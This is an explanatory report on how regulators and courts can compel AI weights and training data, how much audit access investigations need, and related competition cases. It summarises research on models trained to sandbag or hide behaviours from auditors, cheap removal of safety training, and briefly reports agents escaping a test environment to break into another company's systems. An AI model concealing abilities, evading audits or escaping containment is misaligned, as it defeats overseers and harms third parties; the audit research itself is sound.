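# Legal compulsion of AI model weights and training data, and the security risks it creates

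## What model weights and training data are, and how the law can demand them

Regulators, courts and governments can order a company to hand over information. Most of these powers are older than modern AI, and authorities have used some of them to obtain algorithms, source code and training data. The same powers now apply to companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies are called developers, or "providers" in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Compelled access means access to a model, its weights or its data that a developer must give under a legal order.

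An investigator may have good reason to examine a model, such as a suspicion that it was trained on pirated books or that it will help someone build a weapon. But the file needed to answer the question can also be the company's whole product in working form, and every extra copy is another that could be stolen. The severity of this conflict depends on which material the investigator wants and in what form.

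### The materials, and what each can reveal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an unofficial copy of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". With the weights and suitable hardware, anyone can run the model and alter it. An investigator who runs it can find out how it responds to almost any input, including requests that the developer's own service would block. But nobody can read the weights like a contract to find out whether a certain novel was in the training set, or whether an engineer knew about a fault and shipped the model anyway.

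Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which a model learned its weights. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it more narrowly, as data used to fit the model's learnable parameters. The Act has separate terms for validation data (for tuning the training process), testing data (for the check before release) and input data (what the system receives in use). A demand that names only "training data" could therefore miss the developer's tests and its users' conversations. The training data can show whose works and personal details were used, but not how much any one item shaped the model. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, a 2026 survey, found that none of the transparency rules and proposals it reviewed required disclosure of a model's weights or of a work's influence on its outputs.

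Source code means the human-written programs that train or run a model. It shows what the developer set out to do, such as which material to filter out and what to reward, but the weights contain what the model learned.

An investigator who has both the training code and the data can still fail to detect that a model was rigged. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of rigging small models of the kind that score loan applicants and criminal defendants. In the cruder one, they trained a model normally and then edited its parameters to flip one person's result without changing anyone else's. On four standard datasets, they could do this to every person in the validation data except one, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sending the model test inputs would not expose the edit, but the training code and data would, because an investigator could use them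 to reproduce the original model.

The subtler method was to train thousands of defensible variants and keep whichever gave the desired answer. Allowing a 1% loss on their accuracy measure, the team could reverse the decision for between 4.6% and 48.5% of people, depending on the dataset. The code and data reproduce the chosen model faithfully, so an investigator who has both would find nothing wrong. Only a plan filed before training would reveal the manipulation, and none of the 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards that Chou and colleagues reviewed required one. These were small models working on tables of data, so the percentages don't carry over to frontier models, but the same problem probably applies. Frontier models are also harder to check, because repeating a training run costs roughly as much as the original, which few regulators could pay. Emails and records of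 discarded experiments may be better evidence than the model of what a developer knew or chose.

System logs record what a model did in use. Under the AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those that sift job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that logs usually hold inputs, outputs, times, calls to other software, model versions and errors. It argues that they miss how people divided the work with the system and whether anyone really supervised it. Logs are good evidence of what happened in a past incident, but poor evidence of what a model would do in a new situation.

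Technical documentation is the developer's own written account of its model. For general-purpose models, Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of that part of the AI Act, lists its contents, including the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and the type and provenance of the data. This documentation is the easiest material to produce and the safest to store, but its reliability depends on how candid its writers are.

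### Why weights are unlike other business records

Someone who steals a bank's ledger learns about the bank. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model, with all its abilities.

A stolen model comes without most of the developer's safeguards. Request filters, monitoring and the power to close an account run on the developer's servers, so they aren't copied with the file. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is easily undone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. In another, Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples. A likely reason is that late-stage training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, according to a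 passage from Jain and colleagues quoted at the head of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Those models are old, and developers have worked on the problem since. But the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the technical protections for downloadable models immature and reported that people had retrained many such models to disable their safeguards.

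A developer also cannot recall a copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of published weights. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that there is no way to recall all the copies already made. All this evidence comes from weights that developers published on purpose. A regulator with one copy in a locked room is in a far better position, but if that copy leaks, the regulator has no more control over it than a developer has over published weights.

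A leak can also destroy the developer's legal rights, because trade secret protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that trade secret law is often the only protection AI companies have for what they make, since weights come from a mathematical process and lack the human author that copyright requires. The public also has a stake in keeping weights secret. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report to the state any theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, which the law counts as a "critical safety incident".

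Training data poses other risks. A large collection will contain personal details about people who never dealt with the developer, and copyrighted works that the recipient of a copy may have no right to hold. It may also contain hazardous technical material. O'Brien and colleagues work on filtering such material out before training, so that a model never learns it and later tampering is less likely to bring it back. This is a promising safeguard, but a developer that keeps what it filtered out has a file of the most hazardous text in its collection, and an order written to cover "all data considered for training" would include that file.

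Developers also value the secrecy of their datasets for commercial reasons. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block a California law on disclosing training data and called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually only the data and the training code remain secret. Investigators need no legal power to get those weights, and demanding them adds no risk of theft.

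### The legal forms of demand

The table covers the main forms, with European and American examples. Other countries' rules differ in detail.

| Form | Who issues it | Must a judge approve it first? | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (EU AI Act) | European Commission | No | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Special report order (US) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No | After a default notice and 30 days' grace, a penalty for each day |
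| Subpoena or civil investigative demand (US) | FTC, among other agencies | No, but only a court can enforce it | Contempt of court, once a court has ordered compliance |
| Inspection of premises (EU) | National market surveillance authority | Depends on national law | Penalties under national law |
| Order to give access for a test (EU AI Act) | European Commission | No | The same fine as for an information request |
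| Discovery in a lawsuit (US) | The opposing party | No, but a judge settles disputes | Court sanctions, which can include losing the case |
| Requisition | The government | Usually not | Depends on the statute; sometimes prosecution, or seizure |

Regulators use information requests to obtain documents and answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance, but it must state its purpose, legal basis and a deadline. The nearest American equivalent is the special report order. The FTC (2025), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, explains in a memo on its powers that it can also use these orders for wide-ranging studies that do not target a particular offence.

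A subpoena compels testimony or existing documents, and a civil investigative demand can compel more. Govinfo's *§ 57b–1* allows the FTC to require documents "for inspection and copying or reproduction", "tangible things", written answers under oath, oral testimony, or any combination of these. The FTC sent such a demand to OpenAI on a wide range of topics, including possible harm to consumers, according to National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update*. Congress defined documents for this purpose by listing books, records, memoranda, charts and similar items, and it is open to argument whether a file of model weights belongs on that list.

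According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the national authorities that police product safety in the EU can visit companies unannounced, enter their premises, and take samples of a product to take apart. For high-risk AI systems, they can also demand the training, validation and testing datasets and, in limited circumstances, the source code. But *Rule of Thumb* (2026) notes that these powers normally don't let them test the model on new inputs.

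An access order fills that gap for general-purpose models. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to request access to such a model to evaluate it, through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that this may include access to the weights and to the computers that host the model.

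Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The opponent demanding it may be a competitor, and a judge resolves disputes over what must be handed over. In *Kadrey*, a copyright case that authors brought against Meta, the judge ordered the company to produce datasets but refused to make it hand over the raw originals because their size would make that too burdensome (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025).

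In a requisition, a government takes property or commands its use for a public need such as war, rather than to gather information, and usually pays compensation. Courts generally review the requisition only after the government has acted. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

Judges mostly become involved late in the other forms too, but who benefits from the timing varies. A company that gets a civil investigative demand has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the company then openly refuses, the FTC must go to court, and the company risks contempt only once the court has ruled. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for the refusal itself, after setting out its preliminary findings and hearing the developer. The European Commission's *Article 101*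 gives the EU's Court of Justice full power to cancel, reduce or increase the fine, but only after it has been imposed. So an American developer can have a judge review a doubtful demand for weights at little risk at home, but in Europe it risks a fine if it refuses and the court later finds the demand lawful.

### An answer, access or a copy

The danger of using a legal power depends much more on what the authority wants (an answer about the model, access to it, or a copy of it) than on what the power is called.

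An answer is information that the developer produces, such as a sworn list of datasets, the results of its safety tests, or a reply to a written question. Access means that outsiders examine or use the weights or data themselves on systems the developer controls. A copy leaves those systems, and the recipient takes custody of it, meaning responsibility for how it stores, uses, shares and eventually destroys the copy.

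A developer can provide any of these materials in any of these forms. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) similarly separates the parts of a model (its code, its weights and the data behind it) from the styles of access a developer can grant, such as sampling outputs, inspecting or modifying. If a court wants to know whether a developer trained on a library of pirated books, the developer could answer under oath, let an expert search the collection on the developer's machines, or deliver the collection on drives. If the question is whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the developer could report its own test results, let government scientists run their tests on its servers, or send the weights to a government laboratory. Only the last option in each case creates a second place from which someone can steal the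 data or weights.

Access to a model can sometimes give an outsider more than the law demanded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) warns that access through an ordinary programming interface can be enough to extract pieces of training data or to distil the model, which means training another model on its outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. An outsider with the same permissions as the developer's engineers may be able to make a copy that nobody ordered.

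Older laws tend not to distinguish between these forms. The phrase "inspection and copying" made sense for paper, where reading a memo and photocopying it carried much the same risk, but copying a frontier model is much riskier than inspecting it. The 2026 EU regulation instead uses the word "access" for weights, and a developer could plausibly provide access without the file leaving its building.

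## Deciding how much access an investigation needs

An investigator who accepts access instead of a copy still has to decide how much access to request. An investigator with too little may clear a faulty model, but requesting too much raises the risk of theft and gives the developer a good reason to fight the order.

### The levels of access

Researchers usually describe access to a model as black-box, white-box or grey-box. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, and white-box access means examining or changing the model's internal workings. Grey-box access covers whatever lies between, but researchers disagree about what that includes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classes fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability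 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) mostly classes it as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), grey-box access means having a deployed system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals. An order for "grey-box access" would therefore be ambiguous, so a careful order lists the operations that the investigator may perform.

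The easiest place to start is with documents such as design notes and internal test reports, which show an investigator where to look. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have asked about the emoji weighting years earlier. But documents can't establish how a finished model behaves, because the same training procedure can produce models that behave differently.

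Black-box queries test the actual model, which is why Cen and Alur consider them the minimum for any meaningful audit. How much they reveal depends on which version the investigator can query. The public uses the model with all its filters running. A developer can also switch the filters off, show the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering), or offer a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues count all of this as black-box access, although it gives an outsider far more than the public service does. Even with this access, queries can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

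Output probabilities make up for some of that. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before one is chosen. If a model gives a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries, an investigator who sees only text may never come across it, but one who sees the probabilities can calculate the rate directly. But outsiders can use the same probabilities to work out parts of the model's design, such as its size.

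Fine-tuning lets the investigator change the model and test how it then behaves. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting a model gives only a lower bound on how badly it can behave, and that fine-tuning can recover abilities developers tried to remove.

White-box tools go further, letting an investigator read a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes an input) or its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. The investigator can do this remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Remote access allows all ten kinds of test that they list for full white-box access. The only item on their list that needs unrestricted access is copying the parameters.

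That follows partly from their definition, under which remote access permits any process short of copying, so it is a weaker argument against ever handing over weights than it appears. Casper and colleagues describe designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once as an open research problem. They also warn that some results, such as the weights multiplied by activations, might let the recipient reconstruct the weights.

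A copy of the weights, then, mainly gives its holder independence from the developer. The holder can run any test at any time without trusting the developer's servers or telling the developer what the test is.

Training data doesn't fit on this ladder, because it shows how a model was made rather than what the model does. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and a search can also find data planted to corrupt a model. Access to data also comes in degrees. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from a list of excluded topics and sources, through the share of material with both peaceful and harmful uses, to "controlled querying", in which an evaluator searches a dataset without receiving it.

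### Whether deeper access finds more

In 2024, voluntary outside tests of the leading models relied mainly on queries. Casper and colleagues argued that query access was not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor limited to queries can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

They also argued that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to do with queries. For example, investigators might suspect a model of pandering to its users' politics. If queries turn up no examples, that could be luck. But if no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander.

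Later work supports them where a model conceals something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to identify models that another team had trained to hide their abilities. Black-box tests missed hidden abilities. Tools that read the models' internals did somewhat better, and fine-tuning revealed the abilities but also produced false alarms.

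The results in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) point the other way. The researchers trained 56 versions of a Meta model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate each version and make ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. A black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this the most, to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped on some of the easier targets, but one of them cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

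This weakens the 2024 case, though it hardly shows that a public chat window is enough. The winning tool fed the model raw text outside the chat format, which many commercial services don't allow. Its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use its tools well, so a better investigator might learn more from the targets' internals.

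These experiments compare tools at a fixed budget, so they can't tell a regulator whether more queries would make up for shallower access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, from November 2026, takes up that question. The researchers trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as the auditor. They then varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks:

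| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, unless the probe is very small | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect a developer passing off the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises by 0.08 with the raw score behind each prediction, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | Helps up to about 100 queries | Little |
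| Detect lies by a language model | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a dishonest answer above an honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

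For the group gap, more queries can replace deeper access almost completely, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and queries return those outputs. In the faked-answer task, more queries could not replace deeper access. A probe given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries.

Lie detection fell in between. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, the probes scored 0.90 on average, slightly less than the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer. Thirty times the data almost made up for the missing layer, though how much it helped depended on the model. For one of the four, made by the French company Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layer fully.

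A regulator shouldn't use these figures to predict how much each level of access would improve an audit. The classifiers took only five inputs each, and the lie detectors were trained on models that had been told to lie. On kinds of lie absent from training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and maximum data, and deeper access sometimes made it worse. The researchers left access to weights and training data for future work, so the study doesn't show what a copy would add. The results do undermine the assumption that each further level of access improves an audit.

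### When privacy protection hides the problem

A developer may agree to share data only after protecting the privacy of the people in it, and some methods of doing this can ruin the evidence. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits for racial disparity in two models. One predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted who in New York had public health insurance.

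Synthetic data distorted the results most. It consists of invented records that share the statistical patterns of the real ones, and companies often promote it as a safe substitute. Wherever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data made it look smaller, and PrivBayes, a widely known generator, made the groups look equal every time. Handing over less data could also mislead. In the parole case, the model put Black people at a slight disadvantage, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 indicated that the wrong group was disadvantaged. Removing a single important variable could also hide a large disparity.

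Totals with random noise added worked much better. If the developer counts the right and wrong predictions for each group and adds a little noise to the counts, nobody can pick out an individual, and the auditor will rarely reach the wrong conclusion as long as the sample is reasonably large. With more than 5,000 people, even strong noise did little harm. But an auditor who gets only totals can't follow up a suspicion that the totals don't cover.

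Zaccour and colleagues tested only simple classifiers and one kind of question. Still, the problem with synthetic data probably carries over to the conversation logs of a frontier model, because a generator tends to leave out the unusual cases that an investigator wants.

### Three questions worked through

Suppose a competition regulator suspects that a chatbot recommends its developer's own products over better ones. As in the group-gap task, the regulator can ask for advice in thousands of matched prompts that differ only in which company makes which product, and compare the averages. In *AuditBench*, self-promotion was among the behaviours that the agent reliably found through ordinary chat. The regulator must query the product as customers use it, with the developer's standing instructions and any search tool, because the bias may come from those rather than the model. It can also collect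 some answers through ordinary customer accounts, to check whether the developer is giving the regulator specially cleaned-up ones.

A bias that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits missed a model's hidden loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served. A competition regulator starts with a suspected beneficiary, which should help. If the law also requires proof of intent, the regulator needs the instructions, training objectives and emails, because more access to the model won't show intent. The least access that answers this question is therefore black-box queries plus documents.

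Suppose someone complains to a data protection regulator that a model gives out her home address. The investigator should first turn off web search, since the model may have looked the address up. If the model still produces the address, the complaint is largely proved. If it doesn't, a filter may have blocked the answer or another prompt might have worked, so the investigator should repeat the test with the filters off and the output probabilities visible. The investigator can then compare the probability the model gives the real address with the probabilities it gives invented addresses on the same street. A much higher probability for the real address suggests that the model has memorised it.

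A search of the training data on the developer's own machines would show whether the address appeared there and how often. The search has to cover the original records, because a synthetic version would replace the details at issue. Answering this question therefore requires queries, probabilities and a supervised search, but no copy of the weights or the data.

Investigating a dangerous ability hidden behind safeguards requires the deepest access of the three. A safety regulator that asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a biological weapon mostly learns how well the refusals work. To test the ability itself, the regulator needs a helpful-only version with the filters off. Some developers already offer outsiders something close to this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the Chinese company Z.ai had given outside testers a helpful-only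 or base model through an interface.

If that version performs badly, it may lack the ability or may be concealing it. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is the best available way to find out. Taylor and colleagues got false alarms when training also improved models that had hidden nothing. Such results mislead someone trying to detect concealment, but they are still useful to a regulator who wants to know what the model could do in the wrong hands.

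Time can limit such an investigation as much as access does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to reuse old tests. Someone also has to supervise the access, because a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, but the weights can stay where they are.

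### When only a copy would do

The strongest reason to preserve a set of weights is that developers replace models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. If the developer silently updates the model, an outside investigator can't reproduce the behaviour and has no established way to verify which version was running at the time.

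A regulator can preserve the weights without moving them by ordering the developer to keep the version in question and supply its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash later proves that the file hasn't changed since the developer supplied the hash. The regulator also needs the deployment records to confirm that this file was serving clients on the day under investigation.

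The weights alone wouldn't recreate the incident, because the assistant's behaviour also depended on its instructions, the documents it had retrieved and the tools it could use. Systems rarely save some of this, such as the exact text the model was processing at a given moment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. A regulator that spends its first month fighting for the weights could lose more useful evidence in the meantime.

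A copy outside the developer's control is hard to avoid when the developer can't be trusted to keep the file or run the tests honestly, for example because it has already faked results or is about to close. A government might also need a copy to run a test it can't show the developer, such as one built on classified weapons research, although special hardware may eventually make the transfer unnecessary. Such cases should be rare. None of the experiments described here tested whether investigators find more with a copy than with the same tools run remotely, so there is no direct evidence for demanding a copy solely to get better results. Whether the law would accept the demand as necessary is a separate question.

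Regulators can reasonably reply that developers usually decide how much access is enough and have an interest in keeping it limited. Casper and colleagues quote Google's 2021 statement to the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and they call the claim unsubstantiated. A lobbying paper on the draft EU code, filed in the German Bundestag's lobby register, objects that "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators would go "far beyond the still-evolving norms". But developers largely set those norms, since outsiders' access in general depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited".

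Outside investigators can get very little access, as happened after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, so for that model they had less than the black-box access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

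The EU's 2026 regulation moves the decision to the regulator. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the access requested must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means and conditions. A regulator can also misjudge how much access it needs. For example, if it demanded every hidden layer of a language model to catch lies, it might gain almost nothing over demanding a single layer.

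The regulator and the developer could settle many of these disputes with an experiment. The regulator would choose a fault, the developer would train it into a test version of the model on its own servers, and investigators who didn't know the fault would try to find it using the access the developer had offered. If they failed, the developer would have to offer more access. Sheshadri and colleagues have already released their 56 models and investigating agent, so nobody would have to design such an experiment from scratch.

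## Powers of competition and platform regulators, and the algorithms they have obtained

Once a regulator knows how much access it needs, it must find a law that grants that access. Competition and platform regulators have had more practice at this than most, because they have spent years investigating how search engines, online shops and social networks decide what people see. Only some of their laws mention algorithms explicitly, but it can matter more whether a law lets the regulator order a new test, since existing records may not contain the answer.

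### What the laws allow

The European Commission enforces three of these laws directly. It investigates cartels and abuses by dominant companies under Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009). The Digital Markets Act (EUR-Lex) governs "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union) deals with illegal content and the wider risks that platforms create. Its strongest powers apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

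In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) oversees the most powerful digital firms under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. In the United States, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands and can order special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act (available on GovInfo).

| Power | Operative words | Names algorithms? | Can the regulator order a new test? |
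|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 18 | "all necessary information" | No | Not expressly |
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 20 (inspections) | "books and other records related to the business" | No | Not expressly |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 21 | "access to any data and algorithms" | Yes | Not expressly, but it can demand "information about testing" |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 23 (inspections) | "access to and explanations on its organisation, functioning, IT system, algorithms" | Yes | Not expressly |
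| Digital Services Act, Article 69 (inspections) | The same words as Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act | Yes | Not expressly |
| Digital Services Act, Article 72 (monitoring) | "access to, and explanations relating to, its databases and algorithms" | Yes | Not expressly |
| UK Act, section 69 | "obtain or generate information" | No | Yes: "perform a specified demonstration or test" |
| FTC special report order | "reports or answers in writing to specific questions" | No | Not expressly |
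| FTC civil investigative demand | "documentary material", "tangible things", written answers and testimony | No | Not expressly |

The general wording of Regulation 1/2003 may cover source code. A company stores its code in files and uses them in its business, so the Commission has a reasonable argument that code is a "record" that inspectors may copy. If the Commission sends a "simple request" for information, it can fine a company for a false answer but not for failing to answer. If it adopts a formal decision, it can fine the company up to 1% of annual turnover for not answering, and add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

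The FTC's special report orders and civil investigative demands suit different investigations. The FTC can't use special report orders to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, according to EDRM's *Compliance With E-Discovery Demands In U.S. Non-Criminal Law Enforcement Investigations*, so it needs a civil investigative demand if it suspects a developer of misleading its users. The statute, as Justia reproduces it, allows the FTC to send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant material. Each demand must state the suspected conduct and the law that the conduct would break, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute.

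The two EU digital laws mention algorithms but don't define the word. Maastricht University's *Provisions on access to algorithms and datasets in the digital markets act* (2022) warned, when the Digital Markets Act was still a proposal, that a company might supply a general description and refuse access to the source code. Prighter's *Recital 81* (2025), a copy of one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, however, says the Commission should have access to any relevant algorithm, whatever its format and wherever the company stores it. That makes supplying only a description hard to defend, but recitals only guide interpretation and don't create powers. It is even less clear whether "algorithms" includes model weights.

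"Information about testing" covers trials that a platform has already run, such as showing two groups of users different rankings. Large platforms run many of these, so the results can be very useful, but the company chose what to test. The British law goes further. Although section 69 does not mention algorithms, it lets the CMA make a company change how it treats some of its users to generate evidence. The CMA could, for instance, require a search engine to stop promoting its own shopping service to a small share of users and report how their clicks changed. The power has been in force since January 2025, according to *Digital Markets*, and applies to information stored inside or outside the UK.

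CMA officials can insist on watching such a test only if the CMA considers that the company has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an outside expert. They can then watch remotely, much as Ofcom, the communications regulator, can under a separate law. But the power doesn't extend to equipment outside the UK, where a developer may keep its servers. The CMA can also appoint a "skilled person" to examine the company and write a report, and make the company pay for it.

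The CMA can obtain copies too. A court or tribunal can issue a warrant if the CMA's other powers have failed, or would probably fail, to produce the information. With the warrant, officials can search premises, demand passwords and copy files. If copying on site isn't practicable, they can take the files away, and they can keep what they obtain for three months. So the same Act could lead to either a supervised test on the company's own systems or a copy held by the CMA.

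Few AI developers face the full set of British powers. The CMA designated Google's general search service in October 2025, including its AI-written summaries but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA can send an information notice to any company with relevant information, but its power to watch tests applies only to designated companies and those under investigation for a breach.

A regulator that obtains the material may share it with more people than the company expects. The Digital Markets Act allows the Commission and national competition authorities to exchange confidential information. The FTC can't publish trade secrets, but it can pass them to other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. These provisions require officials to keep the material secret but set no technical standard for storing it, so they would be a weak safeguard for model weights.

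The European Commission's powers may soon grow. Investigations under Regulation 1/2003 take five years on average, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), and the Commission began consulting on a revision of the regulation in July 2025. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the options included reaching digital records held away from a company's premises, which would matter for software stored in the cloud. A proposal was scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow in 2027 or later, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). In November 2026 the Commission also proposed giving itself direct powers to investigate and fine companies for breaches of online consumer law, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct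 fining powers* (2026) reported. At present it can only coordinate national authorities in such cases.

### Search and shopping rankings

The Commission's best-known case about an algorithm required little access to the algorithm itself. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service, Google Shopping, a prominent place in search results while demoting rival services. The main evidence the Commission listed when it announced the decision included no source code. It consisted of internal documents from Google and other companies, financial and traffic data, experiments and surveys on how a result's position affects clicks, and 5.2 terabytes of actual search results from about 1.7 billion queries.

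This evidence fit the Commission's objection, which was that Google demoted its rivals but not itself. The Commission did not object to the design of Google's general search algorithm, or to demotion as such. The search results showed that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page, and the click data showed that the first result on page two received only about 1% of clicks. The code might have explained how the demotion worked, but it would not have shown how many customers the rivals lost. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

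The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, less than half the size of the Commission's collection of search results. A regulator can therefore handle a file as large as a frontier model. The Commission's experience does not show that a regulator could keep such a file secure, because search results are of little use to a thief.

The US FTC used similar evidence but reached a different result. It closed its investigation of bias in Google's search results in January 2013, after reviewing more than nine million pages of documents, questioning executives under oath and analysing data on the effects of Google's changes. It concluded that Google had made the changes mainly to improve its product. The two authorities applied different laws to partly different conduct, so the source code would probably not have made them agree.

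The South Korean cases examined a ranking formula in more detail. In October 2020 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) fined Naver, the country's largest search company, about 26.7 billion won (roughly $23 million), nearly all of it for favouring sellers on Naver's own marketplace in shopping searches. The KFTC found that Naver had changed the formula to reduce the scores of products from rival marketplaces. Naver had also guaranteed its own marketplace at least 15% of the places on each results page, and later 20%. In 2013 it began multiplying a sales-based component of the score by 1.5 for its own marketplace alone.

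The KFTC needed to know what Naver had changed, when and why, and a copy of Naver's code from 2020 would not have shown all this. Investigators can find this information in old versions of the code, change records and internal messages. The KFTC's announcement described the changes and their effects, but not the form in which Naver had handed over the evidence.

In October 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court overturned a judgment that had upheld the shopping penalty, and sent the case back to a lower court to reconsider whether the changes had harmed competition. Even after proving that a company wrote a preference into its formula, an investigator may still have to prove that the preference had unlawful effects.

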